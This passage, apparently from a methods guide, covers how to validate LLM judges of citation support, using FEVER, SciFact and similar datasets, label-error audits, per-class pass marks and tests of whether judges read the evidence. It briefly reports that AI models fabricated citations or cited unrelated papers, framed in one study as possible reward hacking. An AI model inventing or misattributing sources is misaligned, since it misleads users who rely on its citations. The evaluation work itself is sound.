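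Two thirds of the 100 AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so a judge that always answered "refuted" would score 66%. This makes 60% agreement on AVeriTeC a very different result from 60% on FEVER. Only two of the ten judges scored above 66%, and one tied with it. The other seven could still be useful, because they may tell some claims apart, which a judge that always gives the same answer can't do.

The team installed all ten models itself, and none is among the strongest commercial models, so the table should not be used to predict how those would perform. Among the ten, size was a poor guide to performance. Of the three Qwen models, the largest did best on FEVER but worst on AVeriTeC, and the smallest abstained least of all ten judges.

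### From three-way agreement to citation support

These rates count some mistakes that do not matter for citations. If the label is "refuted" and the judge answers "not enough information", the two disagree, but both mean that the passage does not support the claim.

Such cases are common. In their main experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and checked which evidence it received. They list 33 claims labelled supported or refuted that ended as "not enough information" even though the judge had all the annotated evidence. Of these, 26 were labelled "refuted". One claim said that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, while the passage described it as science fiction. The annotators treated this as a refutation, but the judge did not. For citation support, "not enough information" was the correct answer in all 26 cases.

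The other seven are real failures, because the label was "supported". In one, the judge did not accept that "started living" meant being born. In two others, it found that two passages each supported part of the claim, but the system's rules required a single passage to support the whole claim.

This does not mean that the ten judges would all score higher on citation support. Their published totals do not show how many refuted claims, or claims without enough evidence, they accepted as supported, and those are the errors that inflate a citation score. An evaluator needs a table of the three original labels against accept and reject, as in this invented example with 800 pairs:

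| Original label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 360 | 40 | Sensitivity 90% |
| Refuted | 6 | 194 | Specificity 97% |
| Not enough information | 50 | 150 | Specificity 75% |

The agreement rate here is 88%, and specificity over all negatives is 86%. Neither figure shows that the judge accepts a quarter of the claims for which evidence is missing.

The result for missing evidence also depends heavily on the passages. In the main experiment, 65 Wikipedia claims had the label "not enough information". The small store held nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, and the system got one of them wrong. For the other 26, the store held annotated sentences for a closely related claim, and the system got 15 wrong.

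The team then let the system search all of Wikipedia. Agreement on FEVER fell from 81% to 62%, almost entirely because of the 34 claims labeled as not having enough information. The system had been right on 24 of these and was now right on 6. On the 66 supported and refuted claims, it went from 57 right to 56. The team did not check whether the new passages settled any of the 34 claims, so some of the labels may be wrong.

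### The Labor Day claim and rules that change verdicts

According to one FEVER claim, Labor Day cannot honour workers for their part in the country's prosperity. The system found the annotated sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring workers for this. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but entered "supported" as its final verdict.

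The software then applied a consistency rule. A verdict of "supported" needs at least one passage that the judge marked as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more. No passage met this condition, so the software changed the verdict to "not enough information". FEVER's label is "refuted", so Pavlíček and colleagues counted an error. For a citation score, the rule corrected the result, because without it the citation would have counted as supported.

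Eight of the ten judges gave at least one contradictory reply of this kind, with a verdict that went against every passage they had assessed with confidence. In 19 of the 27 cases, the passage assessments pointed to the correct label. The reply format seems to have put the verdict before the reasoning, so asking for the reasons first may help, although the team did not test this. An evaluator can also have the program look for contradictions and send those pairs to the judge again.

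The experiment with ten judges used two more rules. A judge had to report that the evidence covered the whole claim before it could answer "supported", and it had to report any conflict between its passages. Together, the three rules changed 114 verdicts to "not enough information". Of these changes, 57 made a correct verdict wrong, 22 made a wrong verdict correct, and 35 replaced one wrong verdict with another. The net effect ranged from four more correct verdicts for the smallest Qwen model to 15 fewer for Muse Glimmer, which often reported incomplete coverage for claims that it called supported.

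For citation support, rules that can only change a verdict to "not enough information" turn some acceptances into rejections and never the reverse, so they can raise specificity or lower sensitivity. Whether the rules help depends on the judge, so the evaluator should save the verdicts from before and after applying them and calculate both rates for each set.

Rules can also flag the wrong claims. In the main experiment, a fourth rule triggered an extra review whenever a claim seemed to report what someone had said. It flagged "35% of revenue goes to states", a claim about Nigeria, because the software mistook the noun "states" for a verb.

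### Five judges on SciFact

Before auditing citations, Goo and colleagues tested their judges on 208 SciFact pairs, 137 with supported claims and 71 with unsupported ones. The table gives their results, with agreement rates calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.46 |
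| OpenScholar's citation check | 0.50 | 0.92 | 64% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 62% | 0.31 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 52% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 50% | 0.16 |
| Accepting everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 66% | 0.00 |

OpenScholar answers questions from scientific papers, and RAGAS is a toolkit for evaluating answers based on retrieved text. DeBERTa-NLI is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

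A judge that accepted every claim would have agreed with the labels more often than four of the five judges did. All five still have a kappa above zero, so each can tell supported from unsupported claims to some extent. AttrScore accepted almost half of the unsupported claims, and DeBERTa-NLI rejected three quarters of the supported ones. Such differences changed the reported share of unsupported citations in the same set of AI-written answers from about 3% to about 18%.

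The test has three limitations. According to the supplement, the unsupported pairs are refuted ones, so the specificities are for contradicted claims and may not apply to claims that merely lack evidence. The supplement also says, contradicting the main text, that the team chose AttrScore's prompt using these same 208 pairs, which would give AttrScore an advantage over the others. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores should not be taken as those of current models.

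DeBERTa-NLI's full name shows that its training data included FEVER. Its agreement rate on a FEVER control set might therefore overstate its accuracy, and evaluators who use a trained classifier as a judge should check its training data first.

### Similar rankings, different verdicts

Three of the judges return a score as well as a verdict, so they can also be compared by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Goo and colleagues found that the three judges did almost equally well by this measure, with AUCs of 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI and overlapping uncertainty ranges.

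AUC does not depend on the cut-off above which a judge accepts a claim. Suppose one judge gives three supported claims scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three unsupported claims 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A second judge gives the supported claims 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, and the unsupported ones 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Both rank every supported claim above every unsupported one, so both have an AUC of 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the first judge accepts four claims, one of them wrongly, and the second accepts none. With cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.25 respectively, both would classify all six claims correctly.

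A strict judge with a good AUC is therefore often worth keeping. The evaluator can lower the judge's cut-off on the development pairs and then measure both error rates on the test pairs. If a judge returns only yes or no, it has no cut-off to lower, so the evaluator has to adjust the prompt instead.

A poorly chosen cut-off can almost eliminate one of the verdicts. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, an NLI model scored five sentences for each claim. The team dropped the model's "neutral" scores and converted the rest into a share for support and a share for contradiction, which add up to 1. The system answered "support" or "contradict" if the matching share was at least 0.52, so it could answer "not enough evidence" only if both shares fell between 0.48 and 0.52.

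The team had chosen 0.52 on 166 claims that were all supported or contradicted, but half of the 2,035 claims in the final test lacked evidence. The NLI model's average F1 across the three labels was 0.32, compared with 0.79 for the best language model, Qwen3 8B. The narrow band probably explains much of that gap. The study also tried a combined judge that answered "support" or "contradict" only if both models agreed. Its F1 was 0.74, lower than Qwen3's alone, because the NLI model often overturned correct verdicts.

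### A 96% agreement rate with six negatives

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* set its 90% pass mark before collecting data, so no one could lower it after a poor result. Checking whether cited works exist is easier than checking whether they support a claim, but the agreement rate is calculated the same way for both.

The pipeline's 96% was only four citations better than labeling every citation real, because six of the 50 were fabricated. The study compares the two with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the citations that one method got right and the other got wrong. The result, p = 0.125, implies that the pipeline caught four of the six fabrications and made no mistakes on the real citations. That is a detection rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from about 30 to 90%, so the pipeline could miss most fabrications or catch nearly all of them.

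In the study's second, harder check, 73 of the 150 citations were fabricated, and the pipeline caught 57 of them (78%, with an interval from 67 to 86%). After weighting for how the sample was drawn, its agreement rate was 72%, compared with 55% for labeling every citation real. The rate in the first check was 96%, but the two samples came from different sets of answers and the second deliberately included more fabrications, so the drop does not show that the pipeline got worse. One person, the study's author, assigned all the labels.

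The second check also found a fault that the first had missed. The pipeline had two stages: a program looked up each citation in databases, and the judge reviewed only those that the program did not confirm. When the judge overruled the program and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. Of 20 citations that the program had confirmed, only 12 were correct. The author then had the judge review 6,852 of the confirmed citations. Citation checks often have a similar first stage, such as a word match that accepts obvious cases, so the control pairs should go through it too.

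### Setting a pass mark for each class

A pass mark should set a separate minimum agreement rate for supported claims, refuted claims and claims without enough information. A judge that accepts every claim then fails on the refuted claims and those without enough information, and one that rejects every claim fails on the supported claims, no matter how many claims have each label.

The minimum should apply to the lower end of the 95% interval, so that a judge is less likely to pass by luck on a few pairs. If the minimum is 85% for each class and the control set has 200 claims that lack evidence, the judge must reject at least 180 of them, or 90%, for the interval to start at 85%. With only 50 such claims, it must reject at least 48. With 400 supported claims, it must accept at least about 355.

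The invented judge with an 88% agreement rate fails this standard. It passes on supported and refuted claims, but it rejected only 150 of the 200 claims without enough information. All five judges in the SciFact test would fail too. AttrScore accepts too many unsupported claims, and the other four reject too many supported ones.

The minimums for sensitivity and specificity need not be equal. Goo and colleagues wanted a tool that flags doubtful citations for a person to check. They put sensitivity first because they considered it worse to discard a good citation than to review one too many. Someone who uses a judge to approve citations without review would put specificity first. The evaluator should write down the minimums and the reasons before running the judge on the test set.

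The class on which a judge fails suggests what to change. If the judge misses that a passage neither supports nor refutes a claim, the evaluator can add a worked example in which the passage is on topic but lacks the fact. If it rejects supported claims, the evaluator can list in the prompt the kinds of inference that count as support, or lower the cut-off for support. Some of the disagreements are worth reading before changing the judge, since FEVER's labels are sometimes wrong. The evaluator should make the changes using development pairs and then measure the revised judge on fresh test pairs.

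## When the dataset's labels are wrong

When a judge disagrees with a gold label, the label may be wrong, but the agreement rate still counts the disagreement as the judge's error. Evaluators therefore need to know roughly how many labels are wrong and which kinds of claims are affected.

### FEVER's own quality checks

Thorne and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.68 for FEVER. This implies that two annotators chose the same label about 81% of the time, if the claims they both labeled had the same mix of labels as the training set. Some of their disagreements were probably between "refuted" and "not enough information", which doesn't matter for checking citations because the evidence fails to support the claim either way. The published figure doesn't separate these disagreements from the others.

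Annotators can agree and still be wrong, so the FEVER team also re-read 227 examples and judged 91.2% of them correct. Of the roughly 20 faulty examples, only four had the wrong label. Most of the others had the right label but too little evidence to justify it.

Thin evidence matters if the judge reads only the sentences the annotators marked. When those sentences establish only half of a supported claim, a careful judge will reject it, and that rejection will count as an error in the control set. Refuted claims don't have this problem, because the correct answer is "not supported" even when the evidence is too weak to refute them. The remaining 8.8% is therefore a cautious estimate of how many claim-passage pairs are faulty. For the labels alone, the rate was 1.8% (95% interval about 0.7% to 4.4%).

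Some labels also depend on context that the judge lacks. For the claim "David Beckham was with United", an annotator, who knew which page the claim came from, would accept a sentence about Beckham's European debut for Manchester United. A judge that is given only the claim and the sentence could object that "United" might mean another club.

### Evidence that the annotators missed

For 1% of the data, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. They confirmed 95.42% of the sentences the regular annotators had marked, but the regular annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' sentences.

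Most of these omissions are harmless. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, mostly film listings, any one of which would have been enough to support the claim. Omissions matter more when the label is "not enough information", because a single missed sentence can make that label wrong.

FEVER's first contest, in 2018, turned up many wrong labels. Volunteers read evidence that the competing systems had submitted for 618 claims. Thorne and colleagues report that 87 claims labelled "not enough information" should have been labelled "supported" (44) or "refuted" (43). Only three claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" had the wrong label. These counts do not give an error rate for the whole dataset, because the organisers deliberately picked more of the claims that many systems got wrong and were looking for missing evidence.

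*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum et al., 2025) studied 150 more claims with this label. The paper's system looks for facts in DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, then searches the web if necessary. Two graduate students judged whether the evidence it found was sufficient for its verdict. At least one said yes for over 70% of the claims. They agreed on 70.7% of the claims, with a kappa of only 0.385. Together, these percentages imply that both said yes for a little under half.

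This does not mean that 70% of FEVER's "not enough information" labels are wrong. The team chose claims for which its system had found evidence, and the students could see the system's verdict. The evidence came from sources that FEVER's annotators never used. In one of the paper's examples, for a claim with a different label, the system relied on a 2024 news story, published seven years after FEVER's copy of Wikipedia was made.

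Many of these errors will not affect a citation judge that reads only the subject's own page. If some obscure page mentioned that Shakira has Canadian citizenship, FEVER's label would be wrong, but a judge that read only the opening of Shakira's page should still reject the claim. Such errors are more likely to matter when the judge reads passages found by a search.

### Label errors in other datasets

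Other datasets used to test judges have label errors too. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had a group of language models label them. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers re-read the example without seeing either one. They found wrong labels in 6.2% to 21.2% of the examples, depending on the dataset. VitaminC's rate was 8.1%, and the original label was wrong in nearly half of its disagreements.

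With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. The models in that study are now old, but the change shows how much label errors can distort a score. GPT-4 had an advantage, though, because its disagreements helped determine which labels the researchers checked.

Seo and colleagues did something similar with 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, not including FEVER. Four language models judged each example and explained their answers. The team set aside the examples on which at least one model disagreed with the label, and had another model discard those with poor explanations. This left 344 examples, which two people each read together with a model's reasoning:

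| Finding | Examples | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

An example could count as ambiguous because the answer depended on how much background knowledge to assume. One example required knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. SciFact had unusually few ambiguous examples, 1 out of 90, compared with 8 out of 100 for ClaimVerify, the set of sentences from AI search engines.

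The team then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and compared nine models it had not used to find the errors. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims, fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second, and its average F1 across the two labels rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

Some of that rise comes from dropping ambiguous examples, on which o1 had almost always disagreed with the original labels and had called more than 80% supported. An evaluator who wants a strict standard for citations might agree with the original annotators on many of these. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full datasets, because they filtered the examples first and did not re-read them all.

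Labels in other fields have been more reliable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which models tended to reject the official answer. The official answer was right in 65.4% of the cases checked and wrong in 23.8%. An evaluator therefore can't assume the label is wrong when models disagree with it, even if several models agree with each other.

A label can also be accurate but measure something other than what the judge was asked to assess. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted one false statement in each set of source passages and had models answer questions from the altered text. Judges then compared the answers with the original passages and flagged any factual error. But the labels, produced by another model, recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted statement.

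When a judge flagged an answer that had not repeated a particular error, the labels made this look like a false alarm. A human reviewer read 25 such cases and found no genuine false alarms. In 22, the judge had caught a different error, such as crediting a lease-accounting rule to the wrong US body. In two, the label was wrong, and one was unclear. With only 25 cases and one reviewer, the true share of genuine false alarms could still be as high as about 12%.

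### The highest score a judge can reach

Wrong labels limit the agreement rate that even a perfect judge can achieve. Suppose 8.8% of the pairs in a control set are wrongly labeled "supported" or "not supported". A perfect judge would disagree with all of those labels and agree with the rest, so its agreement rate would be 91.2%. The 8.8% is the share of faulty examples in FEVER's own check, and the true share of wrong two-way labels may be lower or higher.

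Now take a judge that is right 90% of the time, and assume that its errors have nothing to do with the annotators' errors. It agrees with the label when both are right or when both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.912 + 0.10 × 0.088 = 0.83

A judge with 90% accuracy would therefore appear to have 83%. The evaluator can also work backwards. If *e* is the share of wrong labels, then

accuracy = (agreement rate − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

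With *e* at 8.8%, an agreement rate of 85% corresponds to an accuracy of about 92.5%.

Wrong labels also limit the score a judge can get within each class, which can decide whether it passes. Suppose the passages actually support 20 of 200 claims labelled "not enough information". A perfect judge would reject the other 180, the fewest rejections that would pass if the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval must be at least 85%.

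### When the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes

The calculation changes if the judge and the annotators tend to be wrong about the same pairs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates labelling errors that come from the item itself, from an annotator's lasting habits, and from temporary causes such as fatigue. A judge is unlikely to repeat an error caused by fatigue, but it may well repeat one caused by a claim's wording, which can mislead a model as easily as a person.

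A judge can also learn the errors directly. FEVER has been public since 2018, so a language model may have seen its labels in training. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that memorised a dataset would tend to reproduce its mistakes. In their study, a DeBERTa model trained on other examples from the same four datasets ranked second of nine when scored against the original labels but eighth against the corrected ones, probably because it had learned some of the annotators' errors.

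Let *j* be the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong, and *s* the share that both the judge and the label get wrong. With only two possible answers,

agreement rate = 1 − *j* − *e* + 2*s*

For the judge with 90% accuracy, *j* is 10% and *e* is still 8.8%. The agreement rate then depends heavily on how many of the wrong labels the judge repeats:

| Wrong labels that the judge repeats | Agreement rate |
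|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| One in ten (independent errors) | 83.0% |
| Half | 90.0% |
| All | 98.8% |

If the judge repeats more than half of the wrong labels, its agreement rate overstates its accuracy, and the correction in the previous section makes the estimate worse. The agreement rate can exceed 91.2% here only if the judge repeats some of the wrong labels, so a very high score on FEVER is a reason to check for memorised labels. An evaluator cannot tell from the agreement rate alone which row of the table applies.

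### How to audit the labels

If an evaluator re-reads only the pairs on which the judge and the dataset disagree, and corrects any wrong labels, the judge's score can only rise or stay the same. Each disagreement either remains an error or becomes a correct answer, while pairs on which the judge matches a wrong label still count as correct.

Makers of medical tests have used the same shortcut, known as discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone. One design it accepts is to re-check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

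The invented judge with an 88% agreement rate shows the difference. It agreed with the label on 704 of 800 pairs. Suppose that people re-read all 96 disagreements and a random quarter of the agreements:

| | Pairs | Re-read | What the readers found | Estimated correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 96 | 96 | Judge right on 36 | 36 |
| Agreements | 704 | 176 | Judge and label both wrong on 11 | 660 |
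| Total | 800 | 272 | | 696 |

Eleven errors in a quarter of the agreements suggest about 44 among all of them, which leaves 660 correct verdicts. Adding the 36 disagreements in which the judge was right brings the total to 696 out of 800, an estimated accuracy of 87%. Because the readers checked only some of the agreements, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 89%. An evaluator who re-read only the disagreements would have credited the judge with 740 correct verdicts, or 92.5%.

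To correct sensitivity and specificity as well, the evaluator should sample the agreed acceptances and agreed rejections separately, and scale up each group by its sampling rate. When the judge and the label are both wrong, the original count misses the error, which is a false acceptance if they agreed to accept the claim and a false rejection if they agreed to reject it.

The readers should not know the label, the judge's verdict or whether the two agreed. The evaluator can shuffle all the pairs together and show only the claim, passage and instructions that the judge received. Readers who know that the judge disagreed with a label may look for a fault in the label. Seo and colleagues showed their readers a model's reasoning, which may have persuaded some of them.

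Two people should read each pair separately and then discuss the pairs they disagree on. They need some training, since the untrained online workers Nahum and colleagues hired had a kappa of only 0.07. They should also be able to answer "unclear". The evaluator can then calculate the judge's error rates twice, first counting the unclear pairs as supported and then as not supported.

Careful readers still make mistakes, so it helps to include some pairs with known answers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid claims with known answers among others that specialists were checking in long AI-written research reports. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. After four rounds of reviewing arguments and evidence from AI systems, they got 90.9% right.

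That task was much harder than reading a short FEVER passage, but it shows what blind reading can miss. One compromise is to collect the readers' blind answers first, then show them an argument for each side without saying which side the judge took. The evaluator should do this for the agreements too, and record each reader's answers from before and after seeing the arguments.

An evaluator who corrects labels should use them to score every judge in the comparison. Corrections drawn only from one judge's disagreements with the dataset will tend to favour that judge, so the evaluator should pool all the judges' disagreements before sampling examples to audit. Publishing scores with both the original and the corrected labels lets readers see how much the corrections changed the results.

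## Checking that the judge reads the passage

A judge can do well on FEVER without reading the evidence. Most of the claims concern well-known people, films and places, so a language model can often label them from memory. This mostly goes unnoticed in a control set, because claims that Wikipedia supports are usually true. In real use, a judge that relies on memory will accept true claims whose citations don't support them.

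Useless citations can be common. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) asked models about rare neuromuscular diseases and told them to support every claim with a record from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Of the 577 different records Claude Opus 4.6 cited, only 15% were about neuromuscular disease, 79% were real papers from unrelated fields, and 6% did not exist. A judge that relied on its own knowledge would have accepted an unrelated paper as support whenever the claim was medically sound.

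The fault can also affect only part of a sentence. In an example from *CiteEval* (2025), a model's sentence compares two network devices, hubs and switches, but the cited source supports only the part about hubs. The model added the rest from memory. A judge that has learned how switches work may miss that the source does not cover them.

### What GPT-4o can label without evidence

*ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the 6,666 supported and refuted claims in FEVER's test set. GPT-4o labelled 88.70% correctly from the claim alone, and 89.34% when also given its own summary of retrieved Wikipedia text.

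The summaries changed more verdicts than the small gain suggests. Sensitivity rose from 85.9% to 91.1%, but specificity, calculated from the published precision, fell from about 91.5% to 87.5%. At least 300 verdicts must have changed, so GPT-4o did not ignore the added text.

The result shows that a score of about 89% on supported and refuted claims is not evidence that a judge reads the passage. A judge told to use only the passage might still do so, since the claim-only run included no passage to disregard and a model can know a fact yet follow a text that contradicts it. The summaries may also have lacked the decisive sentence, in which case the annotators' own evidence might have helped more. The test left out claims labelled "not enough information", which include true claims that a judge relying on memory would wrongly accept.

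Answering from memory, GPT-4o mislabelled only about 750 of the 6,666 claims. On the others, a correct verdict could have come from either memory or the passage. In a control set of 600 similar claim-passage pairs, only about 70 would show whether the passage made a difference.

Memory helps judges less on some datasets than on others. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with and without the annotators' evidence. On FEVEROUS, a later dataset that also uses Wikipedia, accuracy was 61 to 64% from the claim alone and 76 to 82% with the evidence. On Climate-FEVER, which has claims about climate change, it was 72 to 83% without evidence and 79 to 85% with it. About 70% of the Climate-FEVER claims have the same label, so some of the claim-only scores are little better than a model would get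 by always giving that label. Evaluators can run this comparison on their own control set, where a large gap means that a judge can't do well from memory alone.

### Knowledge, wording and leaked labels

A model may label a claim correctly without evidence because its training data included the fact or FEVER's labels, or because the claim's wording predicts the label.

In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models already knew the evidence for claims in fact-verification datasets. They had seven models write a passage about each claim from memory. For 68.5 to 83.5% of FEVER's claims, depending on the model and prompt, the passage contained a sentence that followed from the annotators' evidence. The range for SciFact was 28 to 59%. These figures may be too high, because the team removed only near-copies of the claim, so a looser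 paraphrase of a true claim would also have counted.

The wording of a FEVER claim can hint at its label because FEVER's writers made many false claims by altering true ones. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that "did not" appears with the label "refuted" 83% of the time in the training set, and "yet to" 90% of the time. They trained BERT, an early language model, on the claims and labels without any evidence. Its accuracy on the three labels was 61.7%, where guessing would give 33.3%. To estimate how much of this came from knowledge, they trained another classifier whose word representations started out random. It reached 54.1%, compared with 57.3% for the same classifier with ordinary representations, so patterns in the claims explained most of its success. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports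 that a similar model, RoBERTa, reached 79% from the claims alone and 92% with evidence when the dataset included only supported and refuted claims.

These classifiers learned the patterns from FEVER's labels. A general language model that wasn't trained on those labels is less likely to associate "did not" with "refuted", so the problem is most serious for judges trained on FEVER, such as the DeBERTa-NLI classifier.

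Schuster and colleagues also built a test set on which the claim alone is no help. For each FEVER pair, they wrote a contrary claim and a contrary piece of evidence, then combined the two claims with the two texts. One group of four looks like this, with the evidence shortened:

| Claim | Real evidence: Aristotle joined Plato's Academy in Athens | Invented evidence: Aristotle never visited Athens |
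|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens. | Supported | Refuted |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens. | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a judge that always gives a claim the same verdict scores exactly 50%. This "symmetric" set has 956 pairs, and two people who relabelled 285 of them agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. BERT, trained on FEVER with evidence, scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs but only 58.3% on the newly written ones. Training methods designed to reduce the bias later raised scores on the symmetric set to as much as 66%, according to *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020).

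The symmetric set is still a quick check for a current judge, but it has no pairs with missing evidence. It has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on it.

Leaked labels are the hardest of the three causes to establish. The passages that Yoon and colleagues collected suggest that models have learned FEVER's source text, but models could have done so without learning its labels. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been trained on the test data, and that this is hard to measure.

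To check for leaked labels, one can ask the judge to choose among FEVER's three labels without a passage, using claims whose FEVER label is surprising. For example, FEVER labels "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" rather than "refuted", which a model could not infer just from knowing about Shakira's life. A model that often reproduces such labels has probably seen them, especially if it does worse on new claims written to the same guidelines.

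If claims are newly written about recent events, the judge can't have seen their labels or already know whether they are true. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, collected 3,995 true claims about events after the training cutoffs of all their models. An evaluator could build a small set like this and compare the judge's error rates on it with those on FEVER.

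### Four tests on one claim

The tests below use VitaminC's claim that the Prius family has sold more than 5 million cars worldwide.

The evaluator first asks the judge several times, without a passage, whether the claim is true. If the judge answers yes every time, the claim suits these tests, because the judge's belief (the verdict it gives without evidence) could override the passage.

The evaluator sends the judge its normal prompt with the passage left blank, so the correct answer is "not enough information". If the judge answers "supported", it is using its memory despite the instructions. The passage can also be blank in real use, when a web page fails to load.

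The evaluator gives the judge two **irrelevant passages**, first the opening of the Wikipedia page on Labor Day and then a text about the Prius that does not mention sales. Neither supports the claim. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) used random passages in this way and compared statements that the model already rated as true with those it did not. If a judge accepts irrelevant passages for 20% of the claims it already rates as true and 2% of the others, the difference suggests that its prior rating of the claim affects its verdict. If both rates are 20%, the judge is too lenient in general.

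Swapping in a citation from the same document makes a harder test. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) replaces a cited legal case with another cited in the same document, or keeps the case and changes only the page number. An evaluator could similarly swap the citations of two sentences in an AI answer, as long as someone checks that the new passages do not support the claims.

To contradict the known fact, the evaluator changes the sales figure in the passage to 2 million. The judge should then reject the original claim and accept a new claim, supported by the altered passage, that sales are below 3 million. A judge that relies on prior knowledge instead of the passage will accept the original claim, which lowers its specificity, and reject the new one, which lowers its sensitivity.

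The VitaminC pair can test whether the judge reads the passage. The Wikipedia sentence gives sales of 4.7 million before an edit and 5.264 million after it. Only the newer sentence supports the claim, so the judge should reject the claim when given the older sentence and accept it when given the newer one. The test needs the newer sentence because a judge that rejects every claim would pass with the older one alone.

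| Passage | Correct verdict | What "supported" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not enough information | The judge fills the gap from memory |
| Labor Day page | Not enough information | The judge accepts any passage for a claim it believes |
| Sales changed to 2 million | Refuted | The judge's belief outweighs the evidence |
| Older sentence, 4.7 million | Refuted | Careless reading if the judge rejected the 2 million version; belief if it accepted both |
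| Newer sentence, 5.264 million | Supported | Nothing, because this is the correct answer |

A single claim only illustrates the method. The evaluator should use at least 100 claims for each test. Even if a judge accepts none of 100 irrelevant passages, the 95% interval for its true acceptance rate extends to nearly 4%. The evaluator should also report these tests separately from the main control set, because the easy cases in that set would hide the failures.

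### Judges that follow their own beliefs

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a version of the contradiction test on 13 judges. Each judge saw a question and graded a candidate answer against a reference answer. The team then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, so that a candidate matching it should pass and the originally correct one should fail.

On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. Accuracy barely changed when the new reference matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied on their own answer when it conflicted with the reference. The drop was larger for long-established facts than for fast-changing ones, so it may therefore also be large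 on FEVER, whose claims are mostly about settled facts. However, the team tested only question answering and cautions that the result may not extend to fact verification.

Stricter instructions helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before answering increased the loss to 66.2 points with random replacements, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. It is still worth giving the judge instructions like those in *Verifiable by Construction*, to use no outside knowledge and to treat the user's question as context but never as evidence. The judge may not follow them, so the evaluator should run the four tests with the final prompt, particularly if it includes an instruction to give reasons first.

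Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did use FEVER, but they removed evidence instead of changing it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, they had models label supported and refuted claims and name the sentences they had relied on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. Once the evidence is gone, a judge that relies on it should switch to "not enough information", so its accuracy against the original labels should fall to zero.

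After the first deletion, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy on FEVER, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25%. Memory does not explain all of the remaining accuracy. A model may have named the wrong sentences, and other supporting sentences may have remained, since FEVER's annotators missed many of them. After four deletions, GPT-4o-mini still kept 22% on FEVER but only 1% on SciFact, which fits the idea that FEVER's facts are easier to remember.

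Ordinary training on FEVER made the problem worse. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 83% and kept 56% of it after the first deletion. Training raised its accuracy to 96%, but it then kept 89% of that after the deletion. The training examples always included the evidence, so the model was not trained to answer "not enough information". When Deng and colleagues also trained it on the same claims with the evidence removed, its initial accuracy was still 96%, and it kept less than 1% of that after the deletion. Anyone training their own judge should therefore include examples with the evidence removed.

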